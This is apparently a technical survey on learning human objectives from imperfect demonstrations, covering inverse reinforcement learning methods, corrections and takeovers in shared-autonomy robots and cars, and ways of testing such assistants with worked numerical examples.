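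But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the rewards themselves from such a learner. For example, a viewer who soon settles on thrillers might like comedies almost as much or detest them, and their viewing record could be the same either way. This doesn't matter as long as there are thrillers to recommend, but when there are none, or when a thriller costs more, the record gives no basis for choosing what to offer. Assistance depends on trade-offs of this kind, such as how much delay a driver will accept to stay further from a parked van.

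The other assumption is that the person's reward estimates become accurate, but their choices stay somewhat noisy. The differences in reward can then be inferred from how often the person chooses each option. If a viewer with a noise parameter β of 1 settles into watching 70 thrillers for every 20 comedies, the difference in reward is ln(70/20), or about 1.25. For this kind of learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an error guarantee that covers the rewards of all the options.

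A demonstrator's early experimentation distorts the estimate, but the effect fades as more choices are recorded. Suppose the viewer starts by trying ten films of each of three kinds and then watches 70 thrillers, 20 comedies and 10 horror films. Across all 130 films, the estimated preference for thrillers over comedies is ln(80/30), or 0.98. After another 900 films in the same 7:2:1 proportions, it is 1.22. An observer who stopped after the first 30 films would have found no preference. This is a reason to let demonstrators practise before recording, and to keep the date and order of every session.

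Both kinds of learner eventually do well, so neither description fits people who practise a bad habit until it is automatic. Their later recordings are no better than their early ones.

### Why behaviour cannot separate aims from errors

Each repair above uses outside knowledge: what a person can lift, what task they are doing, that doctors choose well, or that learners improve. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that some such knowledge is necessary.

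They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which stands for everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's biases. An observer sees only the result, the policy p(R). For any reward whatever, there is a planner that produces the observed policy. Suppose a driver always stays in the lane. The possible explanations include:

- The driver wants to stay in the lane and is good at it.
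- The driver wants to leave the lane and always does the opposite of what would achieve this.
- The driver wants nothing and steers like this regardless.
- The driver gets a reward for each particular movement of the wheel and never looks ahead.

An optimal demonstrator's objective can also be ambiguous, but the designer can learn more about it by recording the person in different situations. This doesn't necessarily help when the demonstrator makes mistakes, because a driver who always does the opposite of what they want will do so on every road.

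Armstrong and Mindermann find that simplicity doesn't favour the sensible first explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so wanting to leave the lane and failing is about as simple as wanting to stay and succeeding. The last two explanations are close to the shortest possible, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account of a person would probably be longer, because it would also have to specify their biases in detail.

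A one-line proof shows that a planner exists for every reward, but the results on simplicity depend on the programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, and they offer the claim about realistic accounts as a conjecture. They also point out that people judge each other's aims all the time and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

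An assistance system can still rely on normative assumptions that few people would dispute, such as "drivers do not want to crash". Finer questions are harder, such as whether someone who always brakes late enjoys it or misjudges the distance. No amount of braking data can settle that without a further assumption or another source of information, such as asking the driver.

### How far a small modelling error can spread

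Designers will always have a somewhat wrong model of how people choose, so it would be reassuring if a small error in the model led to only a small error in the learned objective.

Hong and colleagues show that a small error in the assumed model of the demonstrator can lead to a large error in the inferred objective. For any set of recordings in a task with continuous actions, they can construct a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose objective is very far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, because it changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the recorded actions.

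They then prove a more hopeful result. Let θ stand for the weights of the objective. Under certain conditions

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's prediction, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to the weights. Halving the divergence halves the bound. The main condition is roughly that an action which becomes less attractive as a weight rises never becomes more attractive again as the weight rises further. That sounds natural, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it. They also assume that one set of weights fits the data best.

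In simulations, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the size of the bias. The simulated people were short-sighted, overconfident about their control, wrong about the power of their thrusters, or still learning the task. To test real behaviour, Hong and colleagues had ten people play a version of *Lunar Lander*, and many of their landings failed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers cloned these people's play and treated the clone as the true human. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the clone, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but each step moved the model directly towards the true human, whereas a designer who doesn't know the true human may fix one bias and leave another. The experiment also had only one unknown number to infer, the position of the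 pad.

Skalse and Abate are much more pessimistic, partly because they measure error differently. Comparing weights can mislead, because doubling every weight changes no decision, while weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but lead to opposite decisions. Their measure is zero when two objectives rank all policies alike and can reach 1 when they conflict. By this measure, an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor γ, or about how the machine responds, can produce an error of 0.5 or more, meaning the two objectives are almost unrelated.

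Suppose, for example, that a program infers objectives on the assumption that people discount future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. Under that assumption, people would behave the same whether or not their objective included a reward of 990 points for entering a certain district and a penalty of 1,000 points for leaving it one step later, since 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 and the two cancel. The program might therefore return an objective with these terms in it. If people instead discount by 0.98, the later penalty is worth only 980 points, and each visit to the district gains 10 points. When the ordinary rewards are around 1 point, those 10 points will dominate every decision.

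Skalse and Abate also prove that even slight changes in the observed behaviour can make the usual models infer the wrong objective. Someone who prefers A to B by 0.01 points chooses A 50.25 per cent of the time under the noisily optimal model with β = 1, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 per cent of the time. A shift of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred objective. Their measure counts this as a complete error because it ignores the strength of a preference. That is too severe if the person hardly cares, but reasonable if they care a lot and their controls are so bad that their choices are almost random.

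The two papers are compatible because they address different cases. Skalse and Abate consider what could happen with any reward function, while Hong and colleagues consider what happens when the weights are well determined and behaviour responds to them smoothly. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their results. For example, a reward function built from lane distance, speed and steering effort cannot reward a driver for entering a particular district. A short list of features therefore protects against some very large errors, although it is a weakness when it leaves out something people care about. A neural network that can represent almost any reward protects less against these errors.

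### Mistakes that reveal more

People's biases can also help a program learn their objectives, if its model of people includes them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated many kinds of biased people and found that some revealed more about their objective than perfect planners did.

Their clearest example is a car that has to merge into traffic. The driver has one of four possible objectives, which weigh speed differently. A driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves in much the same way under all four, merging between two other cars. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead merges if speed matters little, but goes off the road to overtake if it matters a lot. The short-sighted driver behaves worse, but an observer can learn more about the driver's objective from that behaviour.

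Chan and colleagues used log loss to measure how well a program had learned a driver's objective. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the program gives to the true objective. A program that has learned nothing about four equally likely objectives scores ln 4, or 1.386. Their program scored 1.383 after watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead and 0.690 after watching the driver who planned three steps ahead. The second score is about as good as narrowing four possibilities to two.

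The effect also appeared in 20 small random decision problems, where every kind of bias except one was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength. Plain noise was one of these more informative biases. In the three-route example, the ten drives by route C helped to determine the weights, and a perfect planner would never have made them.

This holds only when the program has the right model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues' program modelled biased people as noisily optimal, it often did worse than if it had ignored the recordings and kept its initial guess. For example, someone who looks only a few steps ahead may take a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further off. The program then infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the larger one, and more recordings of the same person strengthen the mistake.

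An approximate model of a person's bias may be enough. In many of the tests, a program that knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that treated mistakes as random noise. Knowing that a person was short-sighted also helped, even when the program assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. But the people were simulated, with one bias each, whereas real people have several at once. And if Armstrong and Mindermann are right, the designer can't discover the kind of bias from the same recordings without assuming something about the person's aims.

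Chan and colleagues suggest training demonstrators to behave irrationally on purpose, for example by planning only a few steps ahead. This would be safe in a driving simulator, even if the car went off the road. The designer would need to check that people had followed the instruction, because a program built for short-sighted driving will infer the wrong objectives from anyone who still plans further ahead.

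## Learning from demonstrators who are not optimal

Most designers have to work with whatever mistakes their demonstrators make. They can't separate people's aims from their errors using recordings alone, so every method of correcting for those errors needs additional information. For instance, a judge might rank the demonstrations, or the demonstrators might explain what they were trying to do. The choice of method therefore depends largely on what information the designer can still get.

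### Ranking the demonstrations

Many people can tell good parking from bad even if they park badly themselves. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used such judgements in a method called T-REX. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, whereas T-REX looks for one that explains their order. For every pair in which run j ranks above run i, the program adjusts the reward R to increase

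P(j beats i) = e^R(j) / (e^R(i) + e^R(j))

The order shows in which direction improvement lies, so a policy that maximises this reward can do better than the best run. Take the one-step steering problem without a machine, in which the driver minimises 4(1 − u)² + u² and the best push is 0.8. Suppose a driver pushes 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on three attempts. A program that uses the average push of 0.6 will infer a tracking weight of 1.5. If the true weight is w, a push of b is better than a smaller push of a only when

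w > (a + b) / (2 − a − b)

If a judge ranks 0.7 above 0.6, w must therefore be more than 1.86, which rules out 1.5. The true weight of 4 fits, and an assistant using it would push 0.8, which is better than anything the driver did. But a weight of 40 also fits, and would lead to a push of 0.98. To set an upper limit on w, we also need to show the judge a run that goes too far. If the driver once pushes 0.95 and the judge ranks that below 0.7, w must be less than 4.71, and the best push lies between 0.65 and about 0.82.

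On video games and simulated robots, T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues also found that it tolerated modest errors in the ranking. It also worked without a judge when the recordings showed a learner gradually improving, because the program could rank later runs above earlier ones.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for a judge in another way. Its method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator, adds more and more random noise to the clone's actions, and assumes that noisier runs are worse. The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in every task except the game Pong. The gains were 77 and 418 per cent on two simulated robots and averaged 39 per cent on the Atari games, excluding one game with a loophole that gave nearly unlimited points.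 These figures somewhat overstate the method's typical performance, because they come from the best of three training runs.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex tasks. Even when it does, the ranking may not reveal a constant error. If a driver always pushes 0.7, noise with a variance of v raises the average squared shortfall from 0.09 to 0.09 + v, and the average squared effort from 0.49 to 0.49 + v. Both rise by v, so any positive weights on the two would explain why the noisier runs are worse. The program can't learn from these runs that the driver pushes too little, although a human judge might notice.

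### Estimating each demonstrator's reliability

Ranking becomes laborious when hundreds of people contribute recordings, but logging who made each one takes almost no effort. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, used this information to estimate how skilled each person is in each situation, without anybody labelling the data. Their program copies people mainly in the situations they handle well, so it can outperform the best individual. For example, one driver may be good at junctions and another at overtaking. The program beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with an average improvement of 7 per cent.

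Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, applied the idea to IRL. They model demonstrator i as

P(a|s) ∝ e^(βᵢ Qᵢ(s,a))

where Qᵢ comes from an objective with weights θ + bᵢ. Everyone shares θ, while bᵢ is the person's own bias and βᵢ is their precision. To update θ, the program compares each person's feature averages with the model's prediction for them and adds up the differences, multiplying each by βᵢ. A careful driver with a β of 2 therefore counts four times as much as an erratic one with a β of 0.5. A program that pools everybody's recordings can't make this distinction, and Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that it performs only as well as the average demonstrator.

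Their method improved on ordinary maximum-entropy IRL by an average of 30 per cent in simulated grids. In a simulated landing task with three imprecise and biased pilots, it scored 1.28 times as much as the best pilot, compared with 0.68 for a similar IRL method. They also added recordings of human players to those of an expert program in the game Q*bert. The human recordings were hard to use because they came from screenshots with different colours and timing. Adding them raised the new method's score from 8,049 to 9,336, while the ordinary method's score barely changed.

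The shared weights θ are hard to separate from the biases bᵢ because a person's recordings depend only on the sum θ + bᵢ. The program could set θ to zero and attribute everything to personal bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani prevent this by penalising large biases, which works best if people's errors roughly cancel. If three drivers' recordings imply tracking weights of 3, 4 and 5, a penalty on squared biases puts the shared weight at 4. But if all three push 0.1 too little, each recording implies a weight of 2.3, so the program will take 2.3 as the shared weight and find no bias. The method is not guaranteed to recover the true reward.

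### Keeping every objective that fits

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without a model of how people choose. The designer instead states the largest amount, εₖ, by which each demonstrator k falls short of the best possible behaviour. The program then keeps every reward r that satisfies

SubOpt(r, dₖ) = max (r·d) − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ

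Here dₖ lists how often demonstrator k takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less, so r·dₖ is that person's score. The maximum is over every policy the machine could follow. Each demonstrator allows a set of rewards, and the program keeps only the rewards in all of these sets, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the final set but never enlarge it. The rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, because otherwise dividing them by a large enough number would satisfy any limit.

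The steering problem gives a small illustration if the weight on effort stays at 1 to fix the scale. One driver always pushes 0.6 and another always pushes 1.0. With the true tracking weight of 4, each of them does 0.2 worse than the best push of 0.8, so the designer states 0.2 for both. For a tracking weight of w the lowest possible cost is w/(w + 1), and the two limits are

0.16w + 0.36 − w/(w + 1) ≤ 0.2, which holds for w from 0.25 to 4

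1 − w/(w + 1) ≤ 0.2, which holds for w of 4 or more

Only w = 4 satisfies both, although neither driver made the best push. Averaging the pushes would also have worked here, because 0.6 and 1.0 average 0.8. But if four more drivers pushed 0.6, the average would fall to 0.67 and the inferred weight to 2, while the feasible set would stay the same.

The result depends on the stated amounts:

| Stated for the driver who pushes 0.6 | Stated for the driver who pushes 1.0 | Weights that satisfy both limits |
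|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Exactly 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 3 to 4.41 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | None |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.33 to 3.10 |

Amounts that are too large widen the set but keep the true weight in it, while amounts that are too small can exclude it. In the third row, no weight fits, which warns the designer of a problem. The last row is more dangerous because one amount is too small and the other is generous, so the program returns a plausible range with no sign that the true weight is missing. Kim and colleagues assume in their guarantees that no stated amount excludes the true reward. They suggest that designers who don't know the amounts start with generous ones and lower them gradually while checking performance on separate data.

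One of their guarantees applies even when no demonstrator is close to optimal. An objective counts as wrong if the truly best behaviour falls more than δ short of optimal under it. In essence, the guarantee requires that under every wrong objective, the truly best behaviour still beats some demonstrator k by at least εₖ − δ. That demonstrator then falls more than εₖ short of optimal, which eliminates the objective. Under every objective that remains, the truly best behaviour is within δ of optimal.

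The steering example meets this condition with δ = 0. If the weight were 3, a push of 0.8 would beat a push of 1.0 by 0.24, more than the stated 0.2. If it were 5, a push of 0.8 would beat a push of 0.6 by 0.32, which also exceeds the stated amount. The condition holds here because the drivers err in opposite directions. If the driver who pushes 1.0 were replaced by one who pushes 0.7, every weight from 1.22 to 4 would remain possible, even with correctly stated amounts.

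Some ambiguity is unavoidable in larger problems, because a constant reward satisfies every limit. Kim and colleagues therefore pick, among the rewards that satisfy the limits, the one that best separates the average demonstrator from a policy known to be much worse, such as one that acts at random.

They tested the method on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 shortcuts. Simulated demonstrators took the shortcuts they knew and otherwise walked. The table gives the amount by which the best policy fell short under the learned reward, so lower is better:

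| Demonstrators | Feasible sets, 1 demonstrator | Feasible sets, 20 | Maximum entropy, 1 | Maximum entropy, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more shortcut than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different shortcut | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the lower row, no demonstrator was near-optimal. Maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved there, because for any given shortcut, 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past it. A second experiment trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required five tools, using demonstrators who could each use only one of them. The model preferred a perfect answer to a slightly flawed one in 70 per cent of comparisons on average, against 32 per cent when trained with maximum entropy.

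Kim and colleagues also show that T-REX can learn the wrong reward from correct rankings. Suppose option A is best, and a judge ranks one person who chose A and two who nearly always chose B above someone who chose C. The judge doesn't compare A with B. A program with a fixed total of reward to distribute gives all of it to B, because this improves the fit to two of the comparisons more than it worsens the fit to the third.

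No people took part in either experiment. In the grid experiment, the researchers stated that every demonstrator loses at most 0.1 and gave the maximum-entropy program the same noise level for all of them, so it could not distinguish reliable demonstrators from unreliable ones. Real drivers would also be harder to describe, because a designer needs a rough idea of the objective's scale before stating that someone loses at most 0.2.

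### Learning from examples with known objectives

A program could also learn how people err from recordings in which the objective is already known. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train one neural network to summarise several recordings of a task and another to predict the reward in any state from that summary. Training minimises the average of

(predicted reward − known reward)²

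If drivers with a true tracking weight of 4 all push 0.7 in the training examples, the networks learn that a push of 0.7 indicates a weight of 4 rather than 2.3. This requires no theory of why people push too little. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and suitable networks, the predictions become as good as the recorded behaviour allows. The result holds only if new users behave like the people in the examples.

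The robot experiments used a simulated arm. The full training set had 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and place it at a destination, but the demonstrations only gestured towards that destination. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer, a policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82. A policy trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and the standard imitation methods scored 0 or less.

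In a harder test, the demonstrator circled around the wrong place:

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Score for reaching | Score for picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The networks could still learn from demonstrations in the wrong place because the error was consistent enough to correct. When the labelled states didn't cover every state the new policy might reach, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the policy exploited.

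All the demonstrators in these robot tests were scripts, and the simulator supplied the rewards. Rewards would be much harder to obtain for real users. An experimenter can set a person's goal by telling them to fetch a particular cup, much as Reddy and colleagues did with the flags in their landing game. But nobody can instruct a driver to consider a close pass exactly as bad as 1.64 extra units of distance. An experimenter could pay drivers according to such a formula, but people may make different mistakes when money depends on their driving. Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to estimate the rewards from ratings, preferences or facial expressions.

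The examples also have to come from people like the intended users. An assistant for users with a tremor, for instance, needs recordings of people with a similar tremor. Collecting 100 demonstrations for each of the 80 tasks in the table would already take 8,000 recordings. That may be feasible for simple goals, given time, but for driving preferences the missing labels are a more basic obstacle than the number of recordings.

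### Asking about one feature

Someone who guides a robot arm with a mug of coffee past a laptop has several things to watch at once. If the distance to the laptop varies a lot between runs, the person may not care about it, or may have been busy keeping the mug upright. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, developed a method that identifies such features and asks for more demonstrations. They give each feature its own noise level:

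P(ξ) ∝ e^(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(ξ))

When βᵢ is close to zero, any weight θᵢ fits the recordings equally well. The program looks for features with a low βᵢ by comparing how much each feature varies in the recordings with how much it varies among simulated demonstrators who do or don't attend to it. Suppose the mug stays within 3 degrees of upright in ten runs while its distance from the laptop ranges from 10 to 60 centimetres. The robot then says it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations that take this distance into account. The program gives the laptop feature a high β and the other features a low β in the new recordings, and does the reverse in the original ones.

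Twelve people tried this with a real arm that they guided by hand. The researchers told them all four aims: to keep the mug upright, low over the table, away from electronics and away from people. In each of three conditions, participants gave three demonstrations for each of two features. The program combined them with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and learned a new reward:

| What the robot did before asking | Change in the quality of the learned reward | Workload rating | Participants who preferred it |
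|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed the path it would take | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature produced a statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small improvement, about 2 per cent of the range between the best and worst available paths. Workload and preferences did not differ significantly. Some participants liked seeing the robot's path because it gave them something concrete to repair.

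The gain depended on how the program weighted the demonstrations. Without the weighting, naming the feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. But that weighting assumes people attended to the right feature, and after watching the robot's path they often chose the wrong one. Naming the feature therefore helps partly because the designer then knows what the demonstrator was thinking about.

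In the study with people, the researchers supplied the correct feature instead of relying on the program to find it. The program found useful features in simulation, where its requests were usually more informative than random ones. It would be less useful when people make consistent mistakes. If someone carelessly passes 10 centimetres from the laptop every time, their demonstrations vary very little, and the program will treat that distance as deliberate.

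### Corrections and takeovers

Users can also correct a machine while it is working. Each correction provides a ranked pair, with the user's change ranked above what the machine was doing. In the steering problem, correcting the machine's push from 0.7 to 0.8 implies a tracking weight above 3, which is consistent with the true value of 4. But if the user is startled and overshoots to 0.95, the same rule implies a weight above 4.71, which excludes the true value.

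Such overshoots matter because real corrections are often poor. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. Their corrections were worse than both ordinary human demonstrations and the actions of a well-trained policy. The supervisors tended to take over when the robot had made no progress for a while, rather than in response to a single bad action. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples.

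The moments before a person takes over from a robot are informative. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) describes a program that learns when a robot's movements need adjusting. When trained on states recorded during people's corrections, the program reacted in none of ten later runs without a person, but it reacted in all ten when trained on the states just before the corrections. In a task where a robot inserted a marker, it still missed 19 of the 36 moments when people had begun a correction.

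Teegavarapu and colleagues use corrections as hints about what to try. Their program gives an action a bonus b if a person took it during a takeover:

target value = task reward + b + γ · (value of the next state without bonuses)

The last term leaves out the bonuses because otherwise the robot could learn to get stuck so that someone would rescue it. If b were 0.5, for example, counting the bonuses in later values would add almost 0.5 to the value of a state one step before a takeover. As the robot improves and people take over less, the bonuses become rarer and the ordinary task reward dominates.

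When one person supervised a real robot arm on three tasks, the method raised success rates by 10 to 50 per cent over other methods and needed almost 30 per cent less human effort. The researchers then used it to improve a pretrained model that controls two arms. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never did. It also poured coffee beans from a test tube in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10, but that difference could be due to chance.

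Takeovers in cars are harder to interpret. *DRARL* (2025), which studies how to improve driving policies using takeovers, warns that drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to the policy, and that a program should filter out these cases. *TakeAD* (2025) avoids the problem by using another driving policy as the expert, which takes over in simulation when certain conditions are met. Its data therefore contain no human takeovers and can't be used to judge how useful they would be.

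In *Q-OIL*, as in π∗0.6, the researchers still defined the objective, which was task success. The robot learned from corrections how to get a bottle into a pocket, but not how fast or how gently the user would like it done. To learn those preferences, a program would have to infer an objective from the corrections, using separate logs of the machine's commands and the user's.

### Matching the repair to the mistake

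| Demonstrator's mistake | Repair | Extra information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips, equally common for everyone | Noisily optimal model | None beyond enough recordings |
| Some people are more erratic than others | Estimate each person's reliability | Who made each recording |
| Different people fail in different ways | Intersect the feasible sets | A safe upper limit on each person's shortfall |
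| Everyone makes the same mistake | Supervised Reward Inference | Many recordings of similar people with known objectives |
| Skill too low to do what the person wants | Rank the runs | A judge who can recognise a better run |
| Still learning the task | Rank later runs above earlier ones | Dates, and evidence that the person improved |
| Wrong beliefs about the machine | Infer the beliefs first, as Reddy and colleagues did | Recordings of tasks with known goals |
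| Too little attention to one feature | Name the feature and ask for new demonstrations | A list of relevant features and a demonstrator who is still available |
| Poor results that the user notices during use | Learn from corrections and takeovers | Logs of both sides, and the reason for each takeover |

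## Testing the assistant and limiting the harm of a wrong objective

None of these repairs guarantees a correct objective, so designers need to test an assistant before anyone relies on it. The tests below start with recordings they already have and end with people using the finished system.

### Predicting runs the program has not seen

Before fitting, the designer sets aside some complete runs, both manual and assisted. After fitting, the program predicts the person's input throughout these runs, given what the machine was doing. Setting aside scattered moments instead would make the test too easy, because neighbouring moments in a run are nearly identical.

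Testing requires both assisted and manual runs. In the one-step steering problem, a program that attributed all the steering to the driver inferred a tracking weight of 9 instead of 4. That weight also fits further assisted runs if the program makes the same attribution. Manual runs expose the error, because the weight predicts a push of 0.9 when the driver pushes 0.8. Similarly, an objective inferred from manual driving can be checked against assisted runs, as it was in Inga and colleagues' study.

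This test can therefore expose a false assumption that people acted without help, but it can miss a false assumption that they acted well. Suppose a driver always supplies seven eighths of the best push, which is 0.7 alone and 0.35 when the machine supplies 0.5. A tracking weight of 2.3 predicts both numbers, so the program can model the driver's behaviour accurately and still have the wrong objective.

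### Comparing with no help and with a hand-designed assistant

People should then do the task with the learned assistant, with no help, and with an assistant whose weights a designer has tuned by hand. If the hand-tuned assistant does equally well, the demonstrations did not improve the assistance. The designer should put equal effort into tuning both assistants, which should differ only in their objectives. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) had participants pick up stationery with no assistance, with ordinary blending and with a new method. It kept the comparison fair by using the same control frequency, input processing and low-level controller for all three.

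Practice and luck can also distort the result. In *SAPS* (2026), 14 people attempted each task three times with direct control and three times with each of three ways of combining their input with a pretrained robot model. Attempts had fixed time limits, and a real-world attempt ended as soon as an object fell over. Setting rules like these in advance stops the experimenter from being more patient with a favoured method.

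An assistant must not be scored by the objective it learned. For example, when the machine does all the steering, an assistant using the inferred weight of 2.3 supplies 0.7, while a well-tuned one supplies 0.8. The learned assistant has the lower cost under the inferred objective (0.70 against 0.73) but the higher cost under the true objective (0.85 against 0.80).

The comparison can thus expose a demonstrator's consistent mistake, unless the hand-set weights contain the same mistake. It doesn't identify the cause, however. Misreading assisted recordings can produce a weight of 9, which makes the machine supply 0.9, and that also has a cost of 0.85. The comparison will also miss the distance to cyclists if neither objective includes it and nobody measures it.

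### Supplying a wrong objective on purpose

Scobee's steering study, which gave people both right and wrong objectives, is a good model for the next test. The designer installs a wrong objective in some runs, without telling participants which, and measures how much they have to do to get the result they want. Tests of driver assistance should use a simulator. The errors should resemble those that the false assumptions produce, such as a tracking weight of 9 or 2.3 instead of 4.

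For blending, arithmetic gives part of the answer. Suppose the driver wants to go straight ahead and the machine steers 20 degrees right. To cancel the machine's share α, the driver must steer left by

20α / (1 − α)

This is about 7 degrees when α is 0.25, 20 degrees when it is 0.5, and 80 degrees when it is 0.8. When α is 1, no amount of steering helps. The experiment also measures how long people take to notice the error and whether they can hold the correction, which the formula leaves out.

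This test exposes a false belief that users can make up for a wrong objective. It can't show whether the objective the designer intends to use is wrong, because the designer supplied the error. Its results, like those of Scobee's study, will also be too reassuring if real users are less able to see the mistake.

Limiting how often the assistant can intervene also limits the harm of a wrong objective. In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) train an assistant that can override the user only a fixed number of times per attempt. After that, the user's actions go through unchanged. With a limit of 50 overrides in 1,000 steps, a wrong objective can directly alter at most 5 per cent of the actions. Their other version penalizes the assistant for each override and adjusts the penalty automatically. If the target is one override in ten steps, each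 override raises the penalty nine times as much as each step without one lowers it. They tested both versions with simulated users in two video games. Limiting the number of overrides doesn't limit how much harm each one can do, and one bad swerve may be enough to cause a crash.

### Recording effort, errors and sense of control separately

An assistant can improve on one measure while getting worse on another, and a single score can hide this. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people guide a robot arm to a can while the machine's share of control over the arm's direction, α, ranged from 0 to 1. The joystick still set the speed. After each setting, people rated four statements about whether they were controlling the arm and whether it obeyed them.

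With more help, the arm generally took a shorter path and people rated their sense of control lower. Across the 120 ratings, longer paths went with a stronger sense of control (r = 0.52). Both depend on α, which sets how much the robot helps, so the correlation doesn't mean that a longer path makes people feel in control. In some attempts with a lot of help, the arm took a nearly direct path and the person still rated their control above neutral.

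The machine in that study always moved toward the right object, so a low rating for control doesn't prove that its objective was wrong. Users may also be unhappy with a short path. Recording the measures separately exposes the false assumption that people want whatever finishes the task most efficiently, but it misses mistakes that users don't notice or don't mind.

Effort is also ambiguous, since someone who barely touches the joystick may be satisfied or may have given up. Comparing the directions of commands helps. Collier and colleagues measured the angle between the user's command and the executed one. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* instead compares the user's command with the robot's, using one minus the average cosine of the angle between them. This cosine measure shows how far the user and robot disagree, while Collier's angle shows how much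 of that disagreement the user experiences. If the user pushes forward and the robot pushes equally hard to the right, the cosine measure is 1 at any α, but Collier's angle is 18 degrees at an α of 0.25 and 45 degrees at 0.5.

In a later part of the study, participants set α themselves with a dial that started at 0.5. The average α stayed near 0.5 in 54 per cent of 192 attempts, and in two thirds of them the participant never touched the dial. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have biased the result. They also cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, in which full autonomy took significantly less effort but average satisfaction was higher with manual control.

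In a survey of 21 people, *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) found that a third party's involvement in programming or operating a household robot reduced the sense of control more than the robot's autonomy did. An assistant trained on an expert's recordings could have the same drawback, so the test should record whose demonstrations trained the assistant and whether participants knew.

### When no candidate explains the user

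Tests before release can't cover every aim a user will have. Suppose a robot arm knows about a cup and a bottle, and the user wants a spoon. On the way to the spoon, the hand makes a detour of 60 units compared with the direct route to the cup, and 64 compared with the route to the bottle. Both are terrible explanations. But the usual calculation considers only the difference between them, so the cup gets a probability of

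e^(−60) / (e^(−60) + e^(−64)) ≈ 0.98

The probabilities of the known goals have to add up to 1, which leaves nothing for "none of these".

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to detect when a person pushes a robot's arm to correct something that the robot's objective leaves out. In the paper's example, a robot carries a cup past a woman, who pushes the arm away because it is too close to her. The robot's objective has no feature for distance from people. Her push also happens to lower the arm slightly, so an ordinary learning program infers that she wants the cup nearer the table.

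Their program asks whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change it can measure. Let u_H be the person's push and u* the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The wasted effort is

W = ‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²

If the person is noisily optimal with a precision of β, the probability of the push is proportional to β^(k/2) · e^(−βW), where k is the number of components in a push. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives the most likely precision:

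β̂ = k / 2W

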